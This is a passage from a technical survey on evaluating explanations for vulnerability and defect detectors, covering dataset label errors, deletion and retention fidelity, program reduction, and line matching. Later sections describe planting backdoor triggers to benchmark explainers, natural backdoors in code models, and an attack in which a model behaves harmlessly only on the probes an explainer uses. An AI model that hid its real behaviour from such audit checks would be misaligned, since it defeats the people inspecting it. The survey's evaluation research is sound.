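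Other edits are a consequence of the fix. If a fix adds a buffer-size argument to a function, the functions that call it must change too, and they are also labelled vulnerable. Croft and colleagues also found that Big-Vul had wrongly identified some commits as vulnerability fixes. Most of these were from Chromium, which accounts for 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable entries.

#### Faults that lie in another function

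In 24.3% of the vulnerabilities in InterPVD, the fix and the point where the fault takes effect are in different functions, with an average of 2.8 functions along the path. For example, the fix for CVE-2015-8662 in the video library FFmpeg added a check to `ff_dwt_decode`, but the out-of-bounds array access occurs at line 329, in `dwt_decode53`. If a detector receives only the first function, its explanation cannot include the line with the out-of-bounds access. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the functions changed by the patch did not contain all the relevant code in 59.7% of its 1,000 cases.

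Even a fault inside the labelled function can be missing from the dataset. One Big-Vul entry has only 23 of the function's original 129 lines. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, so no explanation of that entry can correctly locate the fault.

#### Duplicates

Croft and colleagues found that 17% of functions in Big-Vul, 10% in Devign and 98% in D2A had a near-copy with the same label. D2A's 1.3 million entries contain only about 22,000 different functions, with an average of 57 copies each. Some copies come from successive versions of the same code, and others from functions that developers copied and renamed.

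Duplicates distort a test of explanations in two ways. If a test function also appears in the training data, the detector may flag it from memory, and the explanation then describes a prediction that has little to do with the vulnerability. Removing test functions that had copies in the training data lowered one detector's Matthews correlation coefficient on D2A from 0.774 to 0.141, but made almost no difference on Big-Vul. Copies within the test data also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the evaluator counts nearly the same explanation many times.

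#### One function with both labels

Some datasets label the same function as both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. This affects 47% of D2A and 25% of Juliet, but less than 1% of Big-Vul and Devign. Combining datasets creates more conflicts. Zhang and Chen pooled Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and found that 10.49% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable were also labelled non-vulnerable.

Some of these conflicts are mistakes, for instance when a later patch changes an already fixed function and the fixed version gets the vulnerable label. In other cases both labels are defensible. A SARD function shown by Cheng and colleagues copies 100 bytes into a buffer that its caller supplies, which is safe only if the buffer is large enough. Cheng and colleagues labelled all conflicting samples as vulnerable, so their data can include safe uses that contain no fault to explain.

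This dependence on other code is very common. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* found 151 vulnerable functions in its samples, and the researchers could not confirm any of them from the function alone. One divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on the callers. An explanation of that function can probably do no better than highlight the division, which leaves the developer with the harder question of whether any caller can pass zero. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a lower figure from another study, Mono, which found one CVE in six undecidable from the code in its benchmark, in addition to the 31.0% of labels it corrected.

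### How often the labels are wrong

Three audits have measured label errors in the best-known vulnerability datasets. Croft and colleagues sampled 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers read the code, the fixing commit where there was one, and the original report or tool warning, and judged whether the label matched the reported problem. If they could not tell, they counted the label as correct. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets.

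Zhang and Chen tested labels by running the code. They used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to rebuild each program as it was before and after the fix, write inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and run the programs on those inputs with tools that detect errors such as invalid memory access. The agent went through all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, which cost about $60,000.

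The last three columns show the share of vulnerable labels that each audit found to be wrong. A dash means the audit did not cover the dataset.

| Dataset | Language | Size | Label unit | Croft and colleagues | *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 releases | Java | Nine projects | File; lines derived from fixes | – | – | – |
| Juliet | C/C++ | 253,002 functions, 36.8% vulnerable | Function | 0% | – | – |
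| Big-Vul | C/C++ | 188,636 functions, 5.8% vulnerable | Function; lines derived from fixes | 46% | 61% | 43% |
| D2A | C/C++ | 1,295,623 functions, 1.4% vulnerable | Tool warning, grouped by function | 71% | – | – |
| Devign | C/C++ | 27,318 functions, 45.6% vulnerable | Function | 20% | 50% | – |
| DiverseVul | C/C++ | 18,945 vulnerable functions | Function | – | 35% | 11% |
| PrimeVul | C/C++ | 6,004 vulnerable functions | Function, partly in pairs | – | – | 1% |
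| InterPVD | C/C++ | 769 vulnerabilities | Fixing and triggering statements | – | – | – |

Zhang and Chen's figures are closer to minimums than to estimates, because the agent could not decide or could not test 16% of the labels in Big-Vul, 34% in DiverseVul and 6% in PrimeVul.

The two figures for Devign differ so much partly because the two groups counted different functions as vulnerable. Croft and colleagues could accept a function that calls a vulnerable one, while *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* accepted only the vulnerable function itself. Croft and colleagues' sample contained no functions labelled secure, although *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* suggests that it did, which would have lowered their error rate. They sampled only 70 functions per dataset, so their estimates also have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

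The agent's decisions seem about as reliable as those of human readers. On Big-Vul, it agreed with the human readers in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* in 77% of the cases it decided, and the two groups of human readers also agreed with each other 77% of the time. In a blinded review of 581 decisions, two reviewers supported at least 90% of the decisions in every group, although the reviewers were Zhang and Chen themselves. In most of the disagreements on Big-Vul, the agent had triggered a defect in the function, but the human readers saw none that the commit was meant to fix. The agent confirmed a label if it found any real defect, even one unrelated to the reported vulnerability.

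That matters for line labels, which none of the three audits checked. If a function is not vulnerable, every line label in it is wrong, which is the case for at least about 43% of the functions that Big-Vul labels as vulnerable. Line labels may also be wrong in the functions that the agent confirmed, because the fix may have changed lines unrelated to the confirmed defect. PrimeVul's 1% error rate for functions therefore doesn't mean that 99% of its changed lines are faulty.

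Evaluators often test explanations only on functions that the detector has flagged correctly, as Cheng and colleagues did. Wrong labels also affect this selection. Of the functions flagged by the detector LineVul, 91% were vulnerable according to Big-Vul's original labels, but only 47% were according to the labels corrected by Zhang and Chen. A test that relies on the original labels would therefore include many functions with no known fault and count the explainer's failure to find one as an error.

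### Triggering lines and fixing lines

Even perfect labels would not settle which line counts as faulty. Cheng and colleagues show a short SARD function with two obvious candidates. Line 3 allocates a 50-byte buffer, `data`, and lines 4 and 5 fill it with 49 letters and a terminator. Lines 6 to 8 do the same for a 100-byte buffer, `dest`. Line 9 uses `memmove` to copy 99 bytes from `data` to `dest`, although `data` has only 50.

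Line 9 is the triggering line, where the fault takes effect. The fix leaves it alone and changes lines 3 to 5 so that `data` also has 100 bytes. Those are the fixing lines. SARD marks the triggering line, and Cheng and colleagues added the fixing lines with an automatic rule, which was possible because most SARD flaws have a standard repair. Three invented explanations, each with three highlighted lines, have the following recall:

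| Highlighted lines | Triggering line found | Fixing lines found |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 3, 5, 9 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The top explanation is perfect by one set of labels and useless by the other, and the opposite is true of the middle explanation. Chance levels also differ, since three random lines from this 14-line function include the triggering line 21% of the time but at least one fixing line 55% of the time.

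Which set is fairer depends partly on what the detector could have learned. Line 9 is identical in the vulnerable and the fixed version, so a detector that tells the two apart must use lines 3 to 5, alone or in combination with line 9. A faithful explanation of such a detector may well omit the triggering line.

The problem with fixing lines is that they depend on which repair the developer chose. A developer could instead have repaired this function by copying fewer bytes at line 9, which would make line 9 both the triggering line and the fixing line. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* points out that a patch shows where a developer thought a fix was necessary, but not that every changed line mattered for security.

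The triggering line isn't always obvious either. Li and colleagues, who built InterPVD, define it as the statement at which the program first goes wrong on a given path. A memory leak has no such statement, because the program fails by never releasing the memory. For leaks, they use the function's `return` statement, or its last statement if there is no `return`. This is a reasonable convention, but an explanation that highlights the allocation would get no credit.

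Neither line is necessarily the root cause. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a flaw in FFmpeg in which the program reads a chunk size from a web server's response and never checks whether it is negative. A later statement uses that size to calculate how much to write, and the subsequent writes overflow the buffer. A developer who sees only the writes highlighted still has to trace the size back to the server's response. A dataset can test whether an explanation identifies the cause only if its labels include the unchecked value and its path to the writes.

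### Target models without a shared dataset

No established dataset provides correct explanations for defect predictors that use metrics, at either the file or the commit level. Such a dataset would have to record which metric values made a file or change risky, and probably no one could determine this from a bug report. For commit-level models that read code, researchers can derive line labels from later fixes, though this introduces errors. The lines that Meta's engineers marked as causing outages are a better source, but they come from the company's own code.

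The vulnerability datasets in the table are all in C and C++, so results on them may not carry over to detectors for languages such as Java or Python.

Models that write, summarise or review code also have no established shared dataset of correct explanations. Their benchmarks contain correct programs, reference summaries or human review comments, which can show whether an output is good but not which parts of a prompt led a particular model to produce it. A person could mark the parts that ought to matter, but the model may have used different ones.

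## Fidelity: does the explanation reflect the model's behaviour?

Fidelity tests need no labels, so they also work for models that have no dataset of correct explanations. The evaluator removes the parts of the input that an explanation highlights, or keeps only those parts, and runs the model again. If removing the highlighted parts hardly changes the output, the explanation has probably missed what the model used.

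### Deletion and retention

For detectors that take tokens, Cheng and colleagues altered the $k$ highest-scoring tokens of each sample and averaged the fall in the vulnerability score over all $T$ samples:

$$\text{average score drop} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{*})\big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the score of the original code and $f(x_i^{*})$ the score of the altered code. For detectors that take graphs, they measured deletion and retention separately:

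$$\text{fidelity+} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[f(g_i)-f(g_i^{1-m_i})\big]$$

$$\text{fidelity−} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[1-\big(f(g_i)-f(g_i^{m_i})\big)\Big]$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for highlighted nodes and 0 for the rest. Fidelity+ is the fall in the score when the highlighted nodes lose their features. Fidelity− is one minus the fall in the score when only the highlighted nodes keep their features. The graph's edges stay in place in both cases, and higher values are better for both measures.

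Researchers who study text models use nearly the same measures under other names. If $R$ is the set of highlighted tokens, comprehensiveness is $f(x)-f(x^{\setminus R})$, the fall in the model's output after deleting them, and sufficiency is $f(x)-f(x^{R})$, the fall after deleting everything else. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Cheng and colleagues' fidelity− equals one minus sufficiency, but some papers use the name fidelity− for sufficiency itself, in which case lower values are better.

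In the 20-line example, suppose that deleting the explainer's five lines lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, and keeping only those lines gives 0.85. Suppose also that deleting five random lines lowers the score to 0.80, and keeping only those gives 0.70.

| | Explainer's five lines | Five random lines |
|---|---|---|
| Score after deleting them | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Score after keeping only them | 0.85 | 0.70 |
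| Fidelity+ (comprehensiveness) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Fidelity− | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Deletion changes the verdict (threshold 0.5) | Yes | No |

The explainer's fidelity+ is six times that of random selection. Its fidelity− is only 0.15 higher than random selection's 0.80, which would look like a good result on its own. Random lines do so well because the detector gives a high score to almost any fragment of the function. If it also gave 0.70 to an empty function, an explanation that highlighted nothing would get 0.80 as well.

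The formula adds to the problem because a score cannot fall by more than its starting value, so fidelity− can never be lower than $1-f(x)$. A function that the detector barely flags, at 0.55, still gets a fidelity− of 0.45 if the highlighted code on its own scores zero. Cheng and colleagues saw this effect on Big-Vul, where random selection had high fidelity− and low fidelity+ for their graph-based detectors. They concluded that fidelity− may not be an adequate measure and based most of their discussion on fidelity+.

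Fidelity+ usually rises with the number of deleted lines. Cheng and colleagues found this on SARD, but on Big-Vul, masking more nodes did not always increase the drop in the detector's score. The same explainer's fidelity also varied across detectors and datasets, so the random baseline needs to use the same detector, data and $k$ as the explainer. High fidelity doesn't mean that the highlighted lines are the faulty ones, since Cheng and colleagues found only a weak relation between fidelity and correctly identifying the faulty lines.

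The label-flip rate is the share of inputs for which deletion changes the predicted class:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i^{*})\neq\hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

Counting how often the predicted label flips is easy to understand and matters to anyone who acts on that label, but it discards most of the information in the model's score. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.51 doesn't.

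### How well a local model fits

The fit of LIME's simple model $g$ to the target model is a different kind of fidelity, and $R^2$ is the usual measure:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-\bar{f}\,]^2}$$

The sums run over the altered copies $z$ of the input, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of each copy, and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the target model's outputs. A value of 1 means $g$ reproduces the target model exactly on these copies, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

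A low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust the coefficients, although it can also occur when the model's scores barely vary. If every altered copy scores between 0.89 and 0.91, the denominator is tiny and even trivial errors push $R^2$ towards zero. A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIME chooses $g$ to minimise the same errors. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which presents the LEAF evaluation framework, makes this objection to local fidelity in general. LEAF measures the fit with an F1 score, by checking how often $g$ and the target model classify the altered copies alike, which also favours methods built like LIME. The result also depends heavily on how one draws the copies.

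LEAF adds a measure that does not need any copies. Local concordance compares $g$ with the target model on the original input alone, after dropping every feature that the user won't see:

$$\text{local concordance} = \max\big(0,\;1-|f(x)-g_K(x)|\big)$$

where $g_K$ keeps only the $K$ features in the displayed explanation. SHAP scores add up to the model's output, so its concordance is 1 if the explanation includes every feature, but not necessarily if it leaves some out. In the earlier example with a prediction of 0.70, an explanation that shows only file size accounts for 0.45 (the average of 0.10 plus SHAP's 0.35 for size), so its concordance is 0.75. This matters for defect predictors, whose explanations often show a handful of metrics out of dozens.

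### An early benchmark on security models

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explainers on four security models. Three of the models detect malware in Android apps or PDF files. The fourth is VulDeePecker, a vulnerability detector that takes slices of C and C++ code, replaces names with symbols such as VAR0, and cuts each slice to 50 tokens. Warnecke and colleagues trained it on 80% of 39,757 slices, and it reached an F1 score of 0.819 on the rest.

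They used six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is the score that remains for the original class after removing the $k$ most relevant features, so lower is better. In the 20-line example it would be 0.30 for $k=5$.
- Sparsity is high if most features have a relevance close to zero, which leaves an analyst fewer to inspect.
- Completeness requires a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability is the average overlap of the top features between repeated runs.
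- Efficiency is the time needed per explanation.
- Robustness is resistance to an attacker who manipulates the explanation.

The table shows the VulDeePecker results. The figures for descriptive accuracy and sparsity are areas under a curve, so they don't depend on a single choice of $k$ or relevance threshold. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. LEMNA resembles LIME but combines several linear models.

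| Explainer | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (top 10 tokens) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.00076 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |

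LIME and integrated gradients had nearly the same descriptive accuracy, but fewer than half of LIME's top ten tokens stayed the same from run to run. LIME's reported run time is also too low, because it excludes creating 500 altered copies of the input and running the detector on them. Across all four models, Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME if the user can't access the model's internals.

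LIME, LEMNA and SHAP failed the completeness criterion because they need some altered copies of an input to fall into the opposite class, and for many inputs almost none do. In one of the Android malware detectors, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies fall into the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues judged none of the six explainers to be robust, relying on published attacks instead of running their own.

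The benchmark has no random baseline, so we can't tell from the table whether SHAP's 0.869 is better than the score from removing random tokens. The method of removal also matters. For VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues replaced each removed token with a vector of zeros. Integrated gradients usually measures contributions relative to an all-zero input, and LIME makes its altered copies by setting entries to zero, so the test resembles what these methods already calculate. This resemblance can't fully explain their lead, because SHAP also sets entries to zero and came last.

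One slice in the study copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME highlighted the call to `memmove`, which does the copying, and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A developer would probably prefer LIME's answer because the overflow occurs at `memmove`, but that doesn't show that the detector relied on `memmove`. Deleting each call and rerunning the detector would test which one it used. The explanations also assigned high relevance to many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which Warnecke and colleagues took as a sign that VulDeePecker had overfitted its training data.

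### When the measures disagree

Deletion tests whether the highlighted code was necessary for the prediction, and retention tests whether it was sufficient. Suppose a function has two unsafe copies and the detector outputs 0.90 if either is present. An explanation that highlights only one copy has a fidelity+ of 0, because the other copy keeps the score at 0.90, and a perfect fidelity− of 1. If the detector instead gives a high score only when an allocation and a copy appear together, highlighting the copy alone gives a high fidelity+ and a low fidelity−.

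*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such conflicts can reverse a ranking. The proof adds a third measure, infidelity, which treats the attribution scores $\phi$ as a forecast of how much the output $s$ will fall after a change $I$ to the input:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The proof uses an invented model with four features and calculates infidelity by removing one feature at a time. The table below rescales the outputs so that the model's output for the full input is 1.00. Each row is an explanation, identified by its two highest-scoring features.

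| Top features | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0** |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.070 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, and the one with perfect infidelity scores worst on the other two. Its infidelity is perfect because its scores match the effects of removing each feature alone (0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05). But features 1 and 2 have almost no effect without the other two features. The example shows that accepted measures can contradict each other, but not how often this happens with real explainers.

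According to the paper, an attribution can mean that the prediction depends on certain features, that these features are enough for it, or that the scores predict the effect of each change. The right test depends on which of these the user takes it to mean, so such conflicts don't mean that one measure is right and the others are inaccurate. The paper gives the example of a refused loan. A short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving credit history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in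 the notice.

A code change held back from release could pose the same problem. If its size and its author's inexperience raise the risk score only in combination, a developer who wants it released needs to know that splitting it up would be enough. For that developer, an evaluator should test changing each feature alone, whereas someone auditing how the predictor divides up risk might reasonably prefer the Shapley values. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise argues that no single metric suffices across all tasks. Researchers should therefore report both deletion and retention, or justify in advance choosing only one.

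### Broken code and unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered input is often not valid code. If line 3 of the 20-line function opens a loop, deleting it leaves an unmatched closing brace. If line 8 declares a variable, deleting it leaves later lines referring to an undeclared variable. Such input is rare or absent in the detector's training data, so the detector's score may change for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

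Suppose that deleting line 3 alone lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50, and deleting the loop's closing brace as well brings it back to 0.85. Then the broken syntax caused most of that fall, rather than the content of line 3, and it may account for more than half of the explainer's fidelity+ of 0.60. Replacing tokens with zeros avoids the missing brace but still gives the detector input unlike its training data. The problem is worse for retention because it removes 15 lines instead of five.

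A random baseline helps because deleting random lines also breaks code. However, it fully corrects the score only if deleting the random lines does as much damage as deleting the explainer's lines. An explainer that tends to pick loop headers and declarations would still score too well, because deleting those lines does more damage. Random lines of the same kinds would be a fairer comparison.

In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) show how erratically a model's score can change as code is cut down. They shortened an Android method step by step for as long as Code2Vec, which predicts a method's name from its body, still predicted `onCreate`. The score stayed near 1.0 at first, then fell to 0.46 for `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }`. Removing more characters raised it to 0.86 for `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e);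 }`. The shorter version adds no evidence for the name, so something incidental, perhaps the stray semicolon, must have lowered the earlier score.

Attackers can also exploit unfamiliar inputs. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered copies of an input. These copies differ so much from real data that a program can tell them apart. The attacker uses the real model for genuine inputs and a harmless-looking model for the altered copies, so the explanation describes the harmless-looking model.

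### Program reduction

One reply to the objection is to delete only in ways that leave valid code. SIVAND, the method behind the `onCreate` example, borrows an algorithm called delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program:

1. Cut the program into $n$ parts, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each part alone and on the program without each part.
3. If one of these candidates keeps the original prediction, continue with that candidate. Otherwise, cut the program into smaller parts.
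4. Stop when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

The result is a small program that is enough to produce the prediction, and in which every remaining token is necessary given the others. Rabin and colleagues applied SIVAND to two models that predict method names and two that find misused variables. On average, it removed 61% to 62% of the removable tokens for the first task and 89% to 94% for the second. It removed about as much for wrong predictions as for correct ones (64.8% and 62.9%), so a small remaining program does not indicate that the prediction was correct.

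The original SIVAND generates mostly invalid code. For Code2Vec, which accepts only code that parses, it generated an average of 351 candidates per program, of which only 37 were valid. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced delta debugging with Perses, a tool that removes whole branches of the program's syntax tree and so generates only valid candidates. The new version removed 20% more tokens on average and took about five reduction steps instead of 20 to more than 50. Large methods took about eight minutes instead of 17.

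Keeping the reduced code syntactically valid answers only part of the objection, because a method stripped to its signature and one call still looks nothing like the code the model was trained on. Different ways of reducing the same method can also leave different code. For one method that a model recognised as `main`, reduction by characters kept the word `Main`, reduction by tokens kept the argument `args`, and reduction by syntax kept the method's signature, and each was enough for the prediction. An explainer that highlighted `args` would match only one of these results without being wrong about the model.

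Evaluators therefore have to be careful when using reduced programs to check other explainers. The tokens SIVAND kept overlapped with those with the highest attention weights by 64% for Code2Vec and 73% for Code2Seq, which both predict method names, and by 86% for a transformer that detects misused variables. Rabin and colleagues gave no random baseline for these figures. In the misused-variable task, SIVAND also had to keep every occurrence of the variables involved, whether or not the model relied on it.

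### Edits that keep the meaning, and edits that flip the verdict

Renaming a variable throughout a function keeps the code valid, complete and ordinary-looking. If an explanation is faithful, renaming the variables it highlights should affect the prediction more often than renaming others. Rabin and colleagues included such a test in the 2022 experiment. For each method name, they collected the key tokens, defined as those that survived in at least half of the reduced programs. They then renamed one variable at a time to `var` in the full programs.

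For Code2Seq, 93 of 658 renamings changed the prediction. Renaming a key variable changed it in 80 of 211 cases (38%), while renaming any other variable changed it in 13 of 447 (3%). For Code2Vec, the figures were 18% and 7%. Because the test programs were intact, this is good evidence that the reduced programs contained names the models depended on.

However, renaming can test only names. An evaluator can't replace `memmove` with an arbitrary word without changing what the function does, and vulnerability detectors that turn every name into a symbol such as VAR1 won't react to renaming. The result also depends on the new name, as it did for CodeBERT.

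Counterfactual explanations go in the opposite direction and look for the smallest edit that changes the verdict. *CFExplainer*, the method of Chu and colleagues, does this for detectors that take graphs:

$$\min_{\tilde{G}}\; d(\tilde{G},G)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{y}(\tilde{G})\neq\hat{y}(G)$$

Here $G$ is the original code graph, $\tilde{G}$ is the edited one, and $d$ is the size of the edit, such as the number of removed edges. Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and gradually lowers them until the model's prediction changes. For the FFmpeg flaw with the unchecked chunk size, Chu and colleagues illustrate the result with a single removed edge, the data flow from the statement that reads the chunk size to the one that calculates how much to write.

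A counterfactual is more directly testable than an attribution because anyone can run the detector on the edited graph. But the edited graph may not correspond to any program. In the FFmpeg example, the second statement still uses the chunk size, so real code would still have the data flow that the edit removed. The objection about unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to counterfactuals too.

Edits to the source code avoid this, and a security patch is an obvious candidate. Cheng and colleagues repaired some vulnerable functions by hand, differently from the official fixes, and the detectors still classified a significant portion of them as vulnerable, though they raised fewer false alarms on the official fixes. An edit may therefore remove the fault without changing the detector's verdict, or the reverse, and only the change in verdict matters for fidelity.

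### Retraining the model

Another response is to retrain the model on inputs with features removed. In ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the evaluator removes the features that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on such inputs, a drop is less likely to occur just because the test inputs differ from the training data. The baseline is again to remove features at random.

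ROAR takes considerable computation, because each explainer and each amount of removed code needs its own training run. Six explainers at four values of $k$ would take 24 runs, plus four for the random baseline. A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose the original detector relied entirely on a variable name, and an equally informative comment appears in the same functions. If an explainer correctly identifies the name and the evaluator removes it, the new detector can learn to use the comment instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give a faithful explanation a bad result. *Navigating Disagreement* leaves ROAR out for a related reason, which is that its framework covers only tests that keep the model fixed and change its input.

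### Planting a known answer

All the tests so far infer what the model used from how it reacts to changes. A planted-feature test creates a model for which the answer is known beforehand. For a vulnerability detector, it could work like this:

1. Choose a harmless token, such as an unusual variable name, and insert it into some of the training functions.
2. Label all of those functions as vulnerable, whatever they do, and train the detector.
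3. Check that the detector depends on the token. Inserting it into safe functions should raise their scores sharply, and removing it should bring the scores back down.
4. Run each explainer on functions that contain the token and count how often the token ranks first.

If a safe function has 200 tokens and the planted token appears once, a random ranking puts it first 0.5% of the time and in the top five 2.5% of the time. A working explainer should almost always rank it first. The third step is essential because the planted token is the correct answer only if the detector has learned to use it.

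Security researchers call such a model backdoored and the planted token a trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses triggers in this way to score attributions, because ordinary models offer no ground truth. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text, though it studies backdoors and does not grade explainers. In a clean sentence, a gradient-based attribution gave the most weight to the word "brilliant". Adding the trigger word "entirely" shifted most of the weight to that word.

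Failing this test would be strong evidence against an explainer, but passing it is weaker evidence in its favour. A single token with an overwhelming effect is about the easiest thing to find, whereas ordinary predictions may depend on many weak cues or on combinations of statements. A harder version of the test could plant a combination, such as two tokens that matter only when both are present, and check whether the explainer ranks both highly.

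There appears to be no published planted-feature test of explainers for code models. In the closest experiment, Cheng and colleagues retrained detectors on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, but a detector could use any of several changed lines, so it was only partly known which lines a faithful explanation should identify.

Code models may also depend on suitable tokens that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies natural backdoors, triggers that a model picks up from biased training data. Removing the most biased token from such a trigger weakened its effect much more than removing other tokens, which shows that the model depended on that token. An evaluator could insert these triggers into ordinary functions and check whether explainers rank the most biased token first.

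## Line matching: does the explanation point to the faulty code?

Line matching compares the lines that an explanation highlights with the lines that a dataset labels as faulty. Fidelity tests can show which lines a detector relied on, but not whether those lines contain the fault. An explanation that closely matches the labels can help a developer find the fault. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the explanation may misrepresent which lines the detector relied on, or the detector may have relied on the wrong code.

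### How to score a match

If $E$ is the set of highlighted lines and $S$ the set of labelled lines, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap S|}{|E|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap S|}{|S|}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|E\cap S|}{|E|+|S|}\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|E\cap S|}{|E\cup S|}$$

Precision falls when an explanation includes clean lines, and recall, which some papers call line coverage, falls when the explanation misses lines labelled as faulty. F1 and overlap (also called intersection over union) combine the two.

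Other measures depend on how the explainer ranks the lines. Top-$k$ accuracy is the share of functions with at least one labelled line among the $k$ highest-scoring lines. The mean first rank is the average position of the first labelled line in the ranking. If $m$ of a function's $n$ lines have labels, a random order has an expected first rank of $(n+1)/(m+1)$.

In the 20-line example, the explainer picked lines 3, 8, 9, 15 and 17, and the labels are on lines 8 and 14. Suppose line 8 had the third-highest score.

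| Measure | Explainer | Random (expected) | Best possible with five lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Overlap | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Top-5 hit | Yes | 45% chance | Yes |
| First rank (lower is better) | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Which explainer looks best can depend on the measure. In a 20-line function with two labelled lines, highlighting every line would give perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10. Top-5 accuracy is the same whether an explainer finds one of the labelled lines or both. The mean first rank is misleading if it leaves out the lines that the explainer missed, as it did when Li and colleagues evaluated IVDetect. An explainer that found a labelled line in only one function out of 100, but ranked it first, would then have a perfect mean first rank of 1.

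### Reading effort

For defective lines, researchers often measure how much code a developer has to read. Recall within 20% of the code is the share of all faulty lines that appear in the top-ranked fifth of the code. In the example, that fifth is four lines, including line 8, so the recall is 0.50, compared with 0.20 for a random order. Another measure counts false alarms, the clean lines ranked above the first faulty one, and the example has two.

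LINE-DP ranked 27% of defective lines in the top 20% of the code and typically placed 16 clean lines above the first defective one. In a hypothetical 300-line file with six defective lines, a random order would place an average of 42 clean lines above the first defective one.

In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn applied similar measures to vulnerabilities with LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT. LineVul ranks lines by their summed attention. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) notes that this assumes the highest-ranked lines were decisive for the prediction. On Big-Vul, the top ten lines included a labelled one in 65% of functions. A developer would have to read 0.75% of the code to find 20% of the labelled lines.

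Both results are less impressive than they look. In the 20-line example, ten random lines would include a labelled one 76% of the time.

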